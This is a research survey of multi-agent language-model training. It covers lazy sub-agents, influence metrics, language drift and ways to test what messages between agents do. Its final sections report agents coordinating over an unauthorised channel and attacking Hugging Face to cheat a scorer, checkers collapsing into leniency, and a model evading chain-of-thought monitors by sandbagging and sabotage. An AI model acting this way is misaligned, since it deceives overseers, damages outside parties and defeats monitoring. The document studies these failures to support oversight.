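Option-Critic can perform better with more sub-policies even when each runs for only one step at a time, so the improvement doesn't by itself show that longer-lasting behaviour helps. Liu and Jing (2026) tested this in *When Do Options Help?* by forcing every sub-policy to stop after one step throughout training. In a version of the maze with a penalty of 1 per move, increasing the number of sub-policies from one to eight cut the average path from 963.2 to 122.5 steps with forced stopping, and from 962.5 to 117.4 with learned stopping rules.

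The extra sub-policies helped because where one was stuck on a bad action, another might not be. Under Option-Critic's original settings, a sub-policy explored so little that in many places it settled on an early choice and stopped learning. Liu and Jing found that the average sub-policy was stuck on a bad action in about 60% of the maze, however many sub-policies there were, but the share of places where all of them were stuck fell from 59% to 4% as their number grew.

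Better exploration removed the need for these backups. In the version with a reward only at the goal, Liu and Jing made 10% of actions random during the second half of training, then tested the system without random actions. A single sub-policy needed 55 steps instead of 307, about as few as eight sub-policies needed without the extra exploration.

These results come from small mazes, and learned stopping had no consistent effect when Liu and Jing used neural networks. Still, the results show that extra agents can improve performance without dividing the work. For a team of language models, the equivalent control is a single agent that makes several independent attempts, using the same total computation as the team.

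### A lazy agent in a language-model team

In ReMA, a 2025 system for mathematical reasoning, an upper agent (the "meta-thinking agent") plans and monitors the work, and a lower agent (the "reasoning agent") carries out the steps. They take turns until the upper agent marks the problem as finished. The same model is used for both agents, with different instructions, and every turn receives the same advantage, based on the final answer.

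Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that ReMA's lower agent often left its messages blank or repeated what the upper agent had written. In one example, the agents were asked how many ways the letters of ELLIPSE can be arranged. The upper agent noticed the repeated L but missed the repeated E, and calculated 7! ÷ 2! = 2,520. The lower agent sent a blank message, the upper agent declared the problem finished, and the lower agent copied 2,520. The correct answer is 1,260. The lower agent could have caught the mistake by counting the letters itself.

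To measure how much each message mattered, Zhang and colleagues hid it from the model and checked how much the next message would change. They blocked all attention to the message's tokens, so the model could not use them when it produced the next step. They then compared the model's token probabilities with and without the message, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

influence = Σ *p* × log(*p* ÷ *q*),

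where *p* is a token's probability with the message, *q* is its probability without it, and the sum covers all possible tokens. For example, suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 when the model can see the message. If hiding it changes them to 0.5 and 0.5, the influence is about 0.37. If they change only to 0.88 and 0.12, it is about 0.002.

The study compared the influence of both agents under different conditions, along with the team's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

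| Team | Accuracy on MATH500 | Lower agent's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0% | Substantial |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4% | Far below the upper agent's |
| Trained with ReMA, with prompts against trivial replies | 75.6% | Closer to the upper agent's, but below the untrained level |
| Probably the team trained with the remedy | 78.4% | Not described for this comparison |

The text doesn't identify the fourth team, but its accuracy is close to the 78.6% reported for the remedy in the main results. The first three scores differ by at most six problems, which could easily be chance. The influence measurements are stronger evidence that the lower agent had stopped contributing. During ReMA training, the lower agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the upper agent's grew.

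Developers looking only at the final score could have missed that the second agent wasn't helping. ReMA training raised the average accuracy of a team with 7 billion weights from 50.2% to 52.0% across seven sets of mathematics problems. Developers would have seen the problem by comparing the team with a single agent trained with GRPO, which reached 55.1%.

### Why the lower agent stopped contributing

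Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the way ReMA averages its loss. To stop attempts with many turns from dominating training, ReMA divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns, *T*. Suppose two attempts succeed with an advantage of +1, one in two turns and the other in four. Each turn of the short attempt gets a weight of 1/2, and each turn of the long one gets 1/4. In the first 20 training steps, attempts with blank or copied messages tended to have fewer turns. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this averaging rule favours lazy behaviour.

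They also say that the rule penalises short failures less than long ones, but their formula implies the reverse. With an advantage of −1, each turn of a two-turn failure gets −1/2, while each turn of a four-turn failure gets −1/4. If short and long attempts at a question succeed equally often, the rewards and penalties cancel on average and the division favours neither. It would favour blank messages mainly when attempts that contain them succeed more often than the rest, perhaps because the upper agent can solve those questions alone.

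The experiments suggest that the averaging matters. When Zhang and colleagues restored the division by *T* and kept the rest of their remedy, accuracy fell on all four sets they tested, including from 52.3% to 47.9% on OlympiadBench, a set of difficult problems.

### Restoring the lower agent's influence

The remedy, called Dr. MAMR, removes the division by *T* and gives each step an advantage of

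outcome advantage + 0.1 × influence score + 0.1 × restart score.

The method computes a step's influence score by removing the step and measuring how the probability of the next step changes. It then averages the result over similar steps from other attempts, an approximation that is inspired by the Shapley value and takes little compute. The published formula appears to have the wrong sign, because it subtracts the log-probability with the step from the log-probability without it. A step that made the next step more likely would therefore get a negative score. The researchers' code presumably uses the opposite sign.

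The restart score evaluates the lower agent's new ability to discard earlier work that might mislead it and start again. After a restart, the method hides the earlier work and checks whether the final answer becomes more likely. If it does, the restart earns +1 when the answer is correct and −1 when it is wrong. If the answer becomes less likely, the signs reverse.

With the remedy, both agents' influence grew during training. Average accuracy over the seven sets was:

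| Model | Single agent, GRPO | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55.1% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| 14 billion weights | 58.1% | 57.2% | 62.5% |

On OlympiadBench, the smaller model scored 7.0 points lower without the influence score and 1.8 points lower without restarts. The influence score therefore seems to matter more, although Zhang and colleagues give only one result for each version. They also used extra examples of faulty reasoning and recovery to teach the remedy's model to restart, so the gain over ReMA doesn't come only from the new training rule.

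A message can have a large influence without being useful, for example when it is persuasive but wrong. Rewarding influence could therefore teach an agent to steer its partner without improving the answer. Developers should check high-influence messages against the final result before treating them as evidence of good work. The measure also covers only the next step, so it can miss a fact that the team uses later.

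### Lower agents created to no purpose

A layer can also be active without contributing. For example, an upper agent may create needless lower agents to collect a bonus like Kimi's. Such a team may also keep working for too long. In works collected up to May 2026, Zhang found no method that explicitly trains a team to decide when to stop.

Limiting the number of lower agents can show whether the team needs so many, which counting them can't. In the river example, developers could allow the planner eight searchers, then two, then none. If two searchers give the same accuracy as eight, the other six are useful only if they save time or make the team more reliable on harder questions.

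### A diagnostic procedure

Developers can look for inactive layers by comparing the team with simpler versions of itself and monitoring how the agents work together during training.

1. Before joint training, choose a fixed set of easy and hard questions. Record the team's accuracy, each agent's influence, the length of its messages, and the number of turns and delegations. Repeat the measurements at regular intervals during training.
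2. Remove or replace one layer at a time. Replace the searcher's report with a blank message, a report on another question, and a report from the untrained searcher. To test the planner, give the searcher the original question directly. Also remove groups of agents together, in case some duplicate each other's work.
3. Train a single agent with the same total computation. Removing a layer only at test time can exaggerate its value, because the remaining agents have never worked without it.
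4. Use enough questions. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 75% takes about 1,100 independent questions for each version. Testing both versions on the same questions usually requires fewer.
5. Read a sample of messages wherever the measurements change sharply, and compare the pattern with the table below.

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The lower agent's influence falls, its messages become short or blank, and removing them changes nothing | The upper agent is doing the work alone |
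| Messages are long but have little influence | The lower agent is padding its messages or repeating what the upper agent already knows |
| Messages have a large influence, but accuracy is the same or better without them | The lower agent is steering the answer without improving it |
| The number of delegations rises, but a limit on lower agents doesn't reduce accuracy | The upper agent is creating unnecessary lower agents |
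| Delegation falls almost to zero | The upper agent no longer needs help, or has stopped delegating before learning to do it well |
| Replacing the upper agent's plan with the original question changes nothing | The lower agent is doing the work alone |

A layer can have little influence on easy tasks without being faulty, since a good planner should sometimes answer a simple question without a searcher. With 14 billion weights, the single agent did about as well as the Dr. MAMR team on MATH500 (80.6% against 80.4%) and on the school-level problems of GSM8K (94.5% against 93.7%). On the harder problems of OlympiadBench, the team led by 57.0% to 48.2%.

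A layer's average contribution can understate its value. Suppose that 90% of questions are easy and the searcher makes no difference to them, but on the other 10% it raises the success rate from 30% to 60%. It adds only three percentage points overall, although it doubles the success rate on hard questions. Similarly, a checker that rarely changes anything may be catching a few serious errors, or it may have come to agree with the agent it judges. Developers can distinguish these cases by inserting known errors and counting how many the checker catches.

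If a layer makes no difference even on hard questions, and a single trained agent does as well, developers should remove it. If the layer helped before joint training but doesn't afterwards, they should return to an earlier checkpoint and change the training rule before continuing.

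## Testing what the layers tell each other

A layer that still contributes may no longer do the job its name describes. Layered designs look easy to inspect because every agent has a named role and developers can log every message. If the river team gives a wrong answer, developers can open the log, find the report that puts the Loire's flow at 8,500 cubic metres per second, and trace the fault to the searcher. They can also correct the figure, run the planner again and see whether the answer changes. A single agent's transcript has no fixed point where one part of the work ends and the next begins. Zhang and Emu (2026) report in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* that MAST, a 2025 study, used more than 1,600 annotated records of agent teams to identify fourteen types of failure.

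The role names, however, describe what the designers intended, which may differ from what training produced. Suppose the searcher receives both river questions at once and happens to list the larger river first. The planner may learn to name whichever river comes first, and the searcher then gains from always listing the larger one first. Every report is still true, and the log still looks as if the planner compares the two figures. But the answer would change if someone swapped the sentences, and not if someone swapped only the figures. Role names are even less informative when nobody can read the messages. In DiffMAS, whose agents exchange key-value caches, Yu and colleagues call one agent a critic, but the loss depends only on the solver's answer.

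### A questioner whose questions did nothing

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, trained two small networks on a guessing game with 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. The answerer sees an object. The questioner can't see it but knows which two attributes it has to name, such as colour and shape. They communicate with symbols that have no meaning at the start of training. In each of two rounds, the questioner sends one symbol and the answerer replies with one. After the second round, the questioner guesses the two attributes. Both agents receive the same reward, 1 for a fully correct guess and −10 otherwise, and learn by policy gradient.

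The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest, with three versions of the channel:

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Correct on training objects | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

In the first version, the log contained questions and answers, but the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of symbols, like a catalogue number. The second version had one symbol for each attribute and one for each possible value, but the agents didn't use them that way. The questioner used its first symbol to indicate a pair of attributes, and the answerer's second symbol could be interpreted only together with its first.

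Only the third version produced a compositional language, one built from parts that keep their meaning in new combinations. The questioner sent Y to ask for the shape and X to ask for the colour. A reply of 2 to Y meant "square", and a reply of 4 to X meant "red". Kottur and colleagues shrank the answerer's vocabulary and removed its memory at the same time, so the result doesn't show which restriction mattered more. The test was also small. The percentages match 20, 30 and 58 correct answers out of 78, which would be 13 new objects with six tasks each. Still, accuracy on familiar objects was identical in all three versions, so it could not have revealed how differently the agents communicated.

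### Informative messages that nobody uses

A message can also carry information without affecting the agent that receives it. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling, where a message depends on what its sender observed or is about to do, from positive listening, where the message changes what the receiver does.

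Researchers trained pairs of agents on games in which both agents see a table of payoffs, exchange symbols and then act at the same time. The payoffs changed at random in every round. To measure signalling, the researchers calculated how much an agent's message reduced uncertainty about that agent's next action. This measure is zero if the message and action are unrelated. In games with four actions per agent it was 0.51, so the agents seemed to be announcing their moves. The researchers then trained new pairs, replacing every message with a random symbol before it arrived. The measure was still 0.49, even though the symbols that arrived gave the other agent no information.

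Messages and actions were related by accident, because each agent computed both from the same internal features. The measure was 0.43 even when training never adjusted the weights that produced the messages, and it fell to 0.12 when separate networks produced messages and actions. To test whether the receiver used the message, Lowe and colleagues changed it and kept the rest of the game fixed. In 89% of the smallest games and nearly all of the largest, the receiver's choices barely changed, because it could already get almost all of the message's useful information from the payoff table.

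These agents had partly conflicting rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how often a shared loss would produce the same pattern. But a language-model planner also uses the same weights to write its plan and choose its next step. So even if the plan predicts the planner's own behaviour, that is no evidence that the lower agents follow it. The influence measurements described earlier for lazy agents test for listening, so they can show whether the lower agents follow the plan.

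### English words with new meanings

Joint training can also erode a language that the agents have already learned, which researchers call language drift. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured it with two translation models in a chain, the first translating French into English and the second translating that English into German. The first model was trained by policy gradient, with a reward based on how probable the correct German sentence became, and the second was trained directly on the correct German. The researchers scored both steps against reference translations using BLEU, which measures the overlap of words and phrases on a scale from 0 to 100.

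| Training | English message | German result |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second model only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both models | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with a reward for fluent English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with rewards for fluent English and for matching a picture | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Joint training improved the German by 8 points while the English lost more than half its score. Training only the second model gave about three quarters of that improvement without any drift. A reward for fluency recovered much of the English score, but fluent English can still have the wrong meaning. Lee and colleagues give the example of a grammatical sentence about democracy that stands for two elephants and a lion. They therefore added a reward for English that matched a picture of the scene, which improved both scores again. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering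 Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, also found that agents tuned for task success slowly lost the grammar and meaning of their language. To counter this, they tune a copy of the agent on the task and train the original to imitate a sample of the copy's messages.

Drift can persist even when every sentence is fluent and true. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained speakers to describe one of two pictures so that a listener could pick it out, then compared each speaker's training partner with human listeners. When the speaker had no training in English, its partner picked the right picture 98% of the time and people did so 50% of the time, which is chance. When the speaker learned to write captions and win the game at the same time, its partner was right 94% of the time and people 71%. Another speaker used the word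 "tree" for the ground.

In one experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the right picture. When training adjusted only this choice in the speaker, its partner picked the right picture 88% of the time and people did so 92% of the time. When training also adjusted how both agents processed the pictures, the partner's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. People had to guess, but the partner picked correctly, perhaps because the pair had come to use the phrase for a yellow hat. Lazaridou and colleagues call this pragmatic drift, in which the words keep their dictionary meaning but the pair draws something extra from them. The drop in people's accuracy is small enough that chance could explain part of it.

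### Evidence from current language models

The older agents were small networks that learned together how to communicate. *Beyond tokens* (2026) points out that latent communication between language models starts from large pretrained representations. The older results therefore don't automatically apply to it. The closest recent evidence comes from single models and prompted agents, not from jointly trained layers.

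In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained three models, a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen, on school mathematics. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion weights and were trained five times by reinforcement learning on the final answer and five times by imitation of worked solutions. Other models then read part of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed which answer it would reach. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning learned by reinforcement was harder to follow than reasoning learned by imitation, even at similar accuracy. There was almost no difference for Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, while Llama and Gemma had to learn something new.

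The experiment also suggests that drift has no fixed direction. Llama models were worse at interpreting each other's reasoning when they came from different reinforcement runs than when they came from different imitation runs, and the same was true of Gemma models. Two searchers trained separately from the same starting point could likewise end up with different habits.

Sullivan and Koller prove that imitation sets an upper limit on drift but a reward for the final answer does not. They also argue that limiting drift must limit performance, which would mean that keeping messages readable holds performance back. But their definition of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning, so a model that answers more reliably than people do counts as having drifted. They have not tested the claim about performance in an experiment, and in Lee and colleagues' game the rewards that kept the English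 readable also improved the German.

Language models can invent private codes when asked. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models told to create a vocabulary for a picture game produced variants that outside observers found hard to interpret. This doesn't show that a shared loss would lead a team of models to use that ability.

### Replacing the message

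To find out what a message does, developers can hold everything that precedes it fixed, change only the message, and run the receiver again. Five versions are useful:

1. **The original message again.** This shows how often the answer changes by chance.
2. **A paraphrase**, written by a model from outside the team. If accuracy falls, the receiver depends on the wording as well as the stated content.
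3. **The same message with one fact changed.** If the report gives the Loire the larger flow, the planner should name the Loire.
4. **A message from another task**, of similar length and format. This keeps the form and removes the relevant content.
5. **No message**, or a neutral placeholder.

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied several of these replacements to prompted teams that exchange text. One agent drafts an answer, and a second agent, with its own evidence, gives the final one. Across five receivers and five sets of tasks, the draft overturned 297 (11.1%) of the 2,667 answers that the receiver got right on its own. The receivers clearly acted on the draft's content. In 77 of the 82 cases that the researchers checked, the receiver had copied the draft's particular mistake. When they reversed the draft's conclusion, accuracy moved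 in the expected direction in all 11 combinations they tried.

The role name mattered much less. On one set of questions, calling the draft an "unverified tool output" or giving no source did not detectably change how often it overturned a correct answer.

Versions 4 and 5 answer different questions, and comparing them separates two effects:

(original − none) = (other task − none) + (original − other task).

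The first term on the right is the effect of receiving any message of that kind, and the second is the effect of the right content. Zhang and Emu applied this to LatentMAS, the untrained system in which agents pass on their caches. On a set of school mathematics problems, receiving any message lowered the accuracy of a model with 4 billion weights by 6.17 percentage points and the right content raised it by 5.17, so the total effect was only −1.00 point. On harder problems, the message added 15.00 points, but a message from another problem still added 8.33. Zhang and Emu also let the receiver generate a message for itself with the same amount of computation, to check whether a separate agent adds anything.

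Neither replacement is neutral. A receiver that has never seen an empty message may fail just because the input is unfamiliar, as Lowe and colleagues warn. A message from another question can mislead the receiver, and in *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) it changed 4% to 30% of the receiver's answers, depending on the models and tasks. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) uses a neutral placeholder in the same format as the real message, and *LatBridge* (2026) matches latent replacements to the real messages in subject or task type, length and magnitude. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) adds a control for authorship by showing the same text under the other agent's name.

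### Changing the partner

Two agents that share a convention may pass every test that runs them together, so developers should also test each one with a partner it never trained with. For the planner, this could be the searcher from before joint training, a searcher from a separate training run, or a person who writes the reports. The new partner must be competent, which developers can check by measuring how it performs with its usual team.

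An automatic partner can stand in for people to some extent. Lazaridou and colleagues kept one listener out of joint training and found that its success with a speaker helped predict how well people would do, while the jointly trained listener's success did not.

Developers can test single words in a similar way. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes showing two agents the same events and checking whether they apply a word the same way. A word passes only if their disagreement stays below a set limit, and the agents repeat the test later in case the word's meaning has shifted. When fine-tuned language models used only words that had passed, their disagreement fell by 51%. Such a test could catch "tree" for "ground", but not "Mike has a hat", since both agents would agree about what a hat is.

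### A worked example

The accuracies in this example are invented. Five river teams each answer 200 questions and score 86%. An outside planner scores 84% with reports from its usual searcher and 50% without any reports.

| What the planner receives | Team A | Team B | Team C | Team D | Team E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher's report | 86% | 86% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Paraphrase of the report | 85% | 57% | 86% | 85% | 84% |
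| Report on another question | 41% | 40% | 85% | 80% | 42% |
| No report | 52% | 52% | 85% | 52% | 52% |
| Searcher's report, read by the outside planner | 83% | 55% | 50% | 54% | 56% |

With 200 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about five points or more, so the differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

Team A uses its reports in the ordinary way. Receiving any report subtracts 11 points and the right content adds 45, for a net gain of 34. Rewording the report or changing the planner makes little difference.

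Team B depends on the wording of its searcher's reports. The searcher may have learned a code, such as naming the larger river first, that a paraphrase destroys and an outsider doesn't know. Before concluding this, developers should run the same paraphraser on the untrained searcher's reports to check that the paraphraser isn't dropping figures.

In Team C the planner ignores the reports, and the outside planner's score of 50% suggests that the reports no longer contain the answer. Team D gets 28 of its 34-point gain from having a report on any subject, perhaps because the extra text leads its planner to reason for longer. A longer prompt might have the same effect without a searcher.

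Team E would pass the paraphrase test, but an outside planner can hardly use its reports. We should expect this pattern from a message like "Mike has a hat", because the pair could use "Mike is wearing a hat" just as well.

### Reading and editing latent messages

Developers cannot paraphrase a vector directly, but they can train a decoder, a separate model that uses the latent message to predict something they already know, such as the flow figures in the pages the searcher read. The decoder has to learn the code from examples because training can settle on either sign for a message, as in the two-layer example. Developers should test it on messages it has not seen. Success shows only that the message contains the information. Zhang and Emu treat their decoding test, which predicts whether the sender's answer was right, as evidence of signalling, not of use.

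To test whether the planner uses the decoded content, developers have to change that content and predict the result. One way is to average the messages from cases where the Loire has the larger flow, subtract the average message from cases where the Rhône does, and add the difference to a message about the Rhône. If the decoder has found what the planner relies on, the decoded text should now favour the Loire and the planner should name it. A random change of the same size should have much less effect, as should an edit to an irrelevant detail, such as the language of the source. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* uses a related method inside the receiving model. It takes the difference between the average internal vectors for cooperative and selfish messages and tests its effect on held-out decisions.

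A failed edit is harder to interpret. The decoder may have found information that the planner does not use, the edited vector may be unlike any the planner received in training, or the cache may hold a second copy of the same fact.

### What the tests can't settle

A clean result applies only to the questions tested. If two agents use a private convention on one question in a thousand, a test of 200 random questions has only an 18% chance of including one of those questions. About 3,000 questions would raise the chance to 95%.

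Paraphrasing removes codes that depend on wording or order, but not codes that depend on which facts the sender includes. For example, a searcher could learn to name its source only when it is unsure, and a careful paraphrase would preserve that signal. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (2025) notes that this concern already applies to language models, because in earlier studies of teams trained by reinforcement learning, messages could look readable while carrying other meanings.

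The tests also can't show whether a message is true, because they only measure its effect on the receiver. Team A would produce the same pattern if its searcher invented plausible figures that happened to favour the right river. Developers can rule this out only by comparing the figures with the pages the searcher read. Any further joint training can change the conventions, so developers have to repeat the tests on the version they release.

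### From single messages to whole runs

Each of these tests examines one handover, but some faults build up over many. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues argue in *Position: Accountable Deployment of Agentic AI Demands Layered, System-Level Interpretability* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) that most interpretability methods explain one output of one model and so miss failures that arise between components over time. An earlier review by some of the same researchers, *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026), found similar limits in existing techniques.

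ATLIS, the Agentic Trajectory and Layered Interpretability Stack, is a proposed framework whose five layers are kinds of analysis rather than agents: monitoring behaviour, studying the models' internal workings, linking those workings to reasoning that people can follow, analysing coordination, and checking safety. Developers would apply them at five stages of a system's life. Lightweight monitoring would run all the time, and the more demanding analyses would start when something looked wrong.

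The conference presentation offers a single case study as evidence, in which a hospital system's referrals to palliative care begin to diverge. Monitoring flags the change, deeper analysis traces it to how the system weights its memory and hands over information, and a clinician steps in. Zhu and colleagues use the case to explain how the layers would work together, but they present no measurements. Developers could test the framework by planting known faults in a jointly trained team and comparing how many an investigator finds with ATLIS and with the message log alone.

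## Overseeing a system whose parts share one objective

Faults that build up over whole runs are becoming a practical concern because AI companies now train models to work in teams. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has said that the company sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to achieve objectives together. He said this teamwork is very difficult to train. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work.

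In May 2026, Zhang found that public documents on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code described teams of agents but didn't disclose whether either company trained its agents to coordinate. Brown's remarks partly answer that question for OpenAI, but don't reveal whether all the agents in a team receive the same reward.

Overseeing a team of AI agents requires checkers that catch its errors, messages that show what it is doing, approvals that hold for the whole system, and a way to stop it. Training every part for one objective can weaken each of these.

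### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a shared software store. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it.

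The group developed layers that nobody had designed. One agent opened the message board with a request for help. A later agent with a larger budget took over its notes and, while active, sent about 10% of all assignments. Agents often delegated parts of their assignments to others. When the attack began, other coordinators became more important, so the team never had a fixed hierarchy.

The agents in this evaluation had separate tasks, so it doesn't show how a layered team behaves while it trains under one loss, but their earlier training may be relevant. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says it believes the agents began to improvise channels because they generalised from training in which they were allowed to collaborate. OpenAI's technical report on the incident adds that during one contributing training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication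 stayed roughly constant while serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

These figures don't isolate the effect of training agents together. The same models had also earned rewards for cheating and for probing the computers they ran on. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training produced the behaviour, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded it. A proper test would train two copies of a model identically, except that only one trained with other agents, and then give both the same evaluation. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues report such a test, so joint training is a plausible contributor to the incident but not an established cause.

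### A checker trained on the same reward

A checker is useful if it catches errors that the agent it judges would let through. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its answers wrong and a checker catches 80% of those errors, so 2% of all answers are uncaught errors. If training makes a larger share of the agent's errors the kind the checker misses, the checker may catch only 30% of them, and uncaught errors would rise to 7% of all answers.

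This can happen even if the checker itself never changes. In the following example, with invented figures, the checker catches every arithmetic error and misses every outdated source, and training rewards the agent when the checker accepts its answer:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with arithmetic errors | 8% | 3% |
| Answers with outdated sources | 2% | 7% |
| Answers the checker accepts | 92% | 97% |
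| Wrong answers the checker accepts | 2% | 7% |
| Checker's score on a standard test | 80% | 80% |

The reward rises although the agent is wrong as often as before. The standard test doesn't reveal the problem because it still contains four arithmetic errors for every outdated source. *Honesty Is a Race* cites recent work on when a fixed, imperfect checker raises the reward while correctness falls.

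A shared reward doesn't always have this effect. If developers know the right answers and base the reward on them, every error that gets through lowers the reward, so a checker that shares it learns to catch errors. The danger arises when the reward comes from the checker's own verdict, or when it doesn't penalize the errors the checker misses. Either is likely on tasks where nobody knows the right answer in advance, which are the tasks that most need a checker.

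If the checker learns too, it can raise the reward by becoming more lenient. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes this as "always-yes collapse" in a model that both writes answers and judges them. Training does not favor better answers over more generous judgments, because both raise the reward. In one experiment, the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell by about 19 points over 400 training steps and ended well below where it began. The two roles shared weights as well as an objective, which made the collapse easier, but a separate checker would have the same incentive if its verdicts determined its reward.

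Checkers can also collapse in other ways. *CoVerRL* (2026) reports that under an earlier method, which trained without known answers, the checker came to reject every solution. Accuracy after self-correction fell from about 45% to nearly zero. *$V_1$* (2026) describes a checker that scores every solution 0.5, and a model that learns to write empty solutions because it also earns reward for recognising them as wrong.

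A checker can also lose its independence during a conversation. *PROVE* (2026) tests a model that plays both worker and checker over ten episodes. As checker, it should accept work only when it has the complete log. The untrained model followed this rule in the first episode, but it became more likely to give in each time it was told its verdict was wrong, from 30% after one contradiction to 83% after three. After the model was trained with a separate reward for evidence-based verdicts, this rate stayed at or below 5%, and its success as a worker did not detectably change. The comparison covers only ten test sequences, but it shows that two roles can share weights while having some separate rewards.

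Wijk and colleagues faced a similar difficulty when they investigated the Hugging Face incident. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents involved. They found that the model often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had given a malicious software change a harmless description. They found no specific case of the model lying, but could not rule it out.

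Adding more checkers helps only if they miss different errors. Three checkers that each miss 20% of errors independently will together miss 0.8%, but three copies that miss the same errors will still miss 20%.

There is also a good argument for training the checker with the team. When CoVerRL froze its checker, the checker's feedback hardly helped the model correct itself. *$V_1$* trained the two roles together and, once it had blocked the collapses, produced better solutions than ordinary reinforcement learning. Developers can therefore use a jointly trained checker to improve the work and a separate checker, kept out of training, to judge the result. They should test both on the team's current errors. If the team is wrong 10% of the time, people who check 500 answers by hand will find about 50 errors, which is enough to distinguish a checker that catches 80% of errors from one that catches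 30%.

### Messages that help the team but not the supervisor

The shared loss measures only the result, so training can remove information from the agents' messages that matters to a supervisor if the agents perform slightly better without it.

Suppose the searcher is unsure of its figures on 100 out of every 1,000 questions. If it includes a warning, the planner asks again and sometimes runs out of time, so the team answers 60 of the 100 correctly. If it leaves out the warning, the planner uses the figures as they are and the team answers 64 correctly. The team answers 855 of the other 900 questions correctly either way. Leaving out the warning therefore raises the total from 915 correct answers to 919, so training favours it.

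The supervisor loses much more than the team gains. With warnings, someone who checked the 100 marked answers would find 40 errors, but without warnings they would have to choose 100 answers at random and find about eight. Every message would still be in plain English, and no report would contain a false statement about the rivers.

Training puts more pressure on messages between agents than on private reasoning. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, a record of its working, before it acts. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI tries to avoid training on these records, which should reduce the model's incentive to make them look good. Messages lack this protection because another agent reads them and its response affects the reward. Private reasoning can still become less clear, as it did in the earlier experiment in which small Llama and Gemma models learned from final answers alone.

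The Hugging Face agents openly stated their plans to cheat in their chains of thought, but people found the agents' messages to each other hard to interpret without a lot of context. The messages were directory names, mostly strings of capitals and abbreviations, so much of the difficulty may have come from the channel. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, warn that agents could also coordinate through exchanges that look harmless even to someone who sees all of them.

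The most prominent recent case of reasoning becoming less informative involves a single model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI released it in September 2026, the company announced that its monitorability, the extent to which a chain of thought reveals misbehaviour, had fallen compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary text.

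OpenAI bases its warning largely on these adversarial tests. *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* quotes the system card on other tests, in which OpenAI did not change the signals that reach the monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a finding that monitorability was significantly lower at most output lengths.

OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If the flags depend on what the chain of thought reveals, the drop could mean either that Astra misbehaved less or that the monitor missed more. For example, a monitor that catches 90% of 100 incidents raises 90 flags. The count would halve to 45 if there were only 50 incidents, or if there were still 100 and the monitor caught only 45% of them. OpenAI's other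 evaluations, in which Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope, support the explanation that it misbehaved less.

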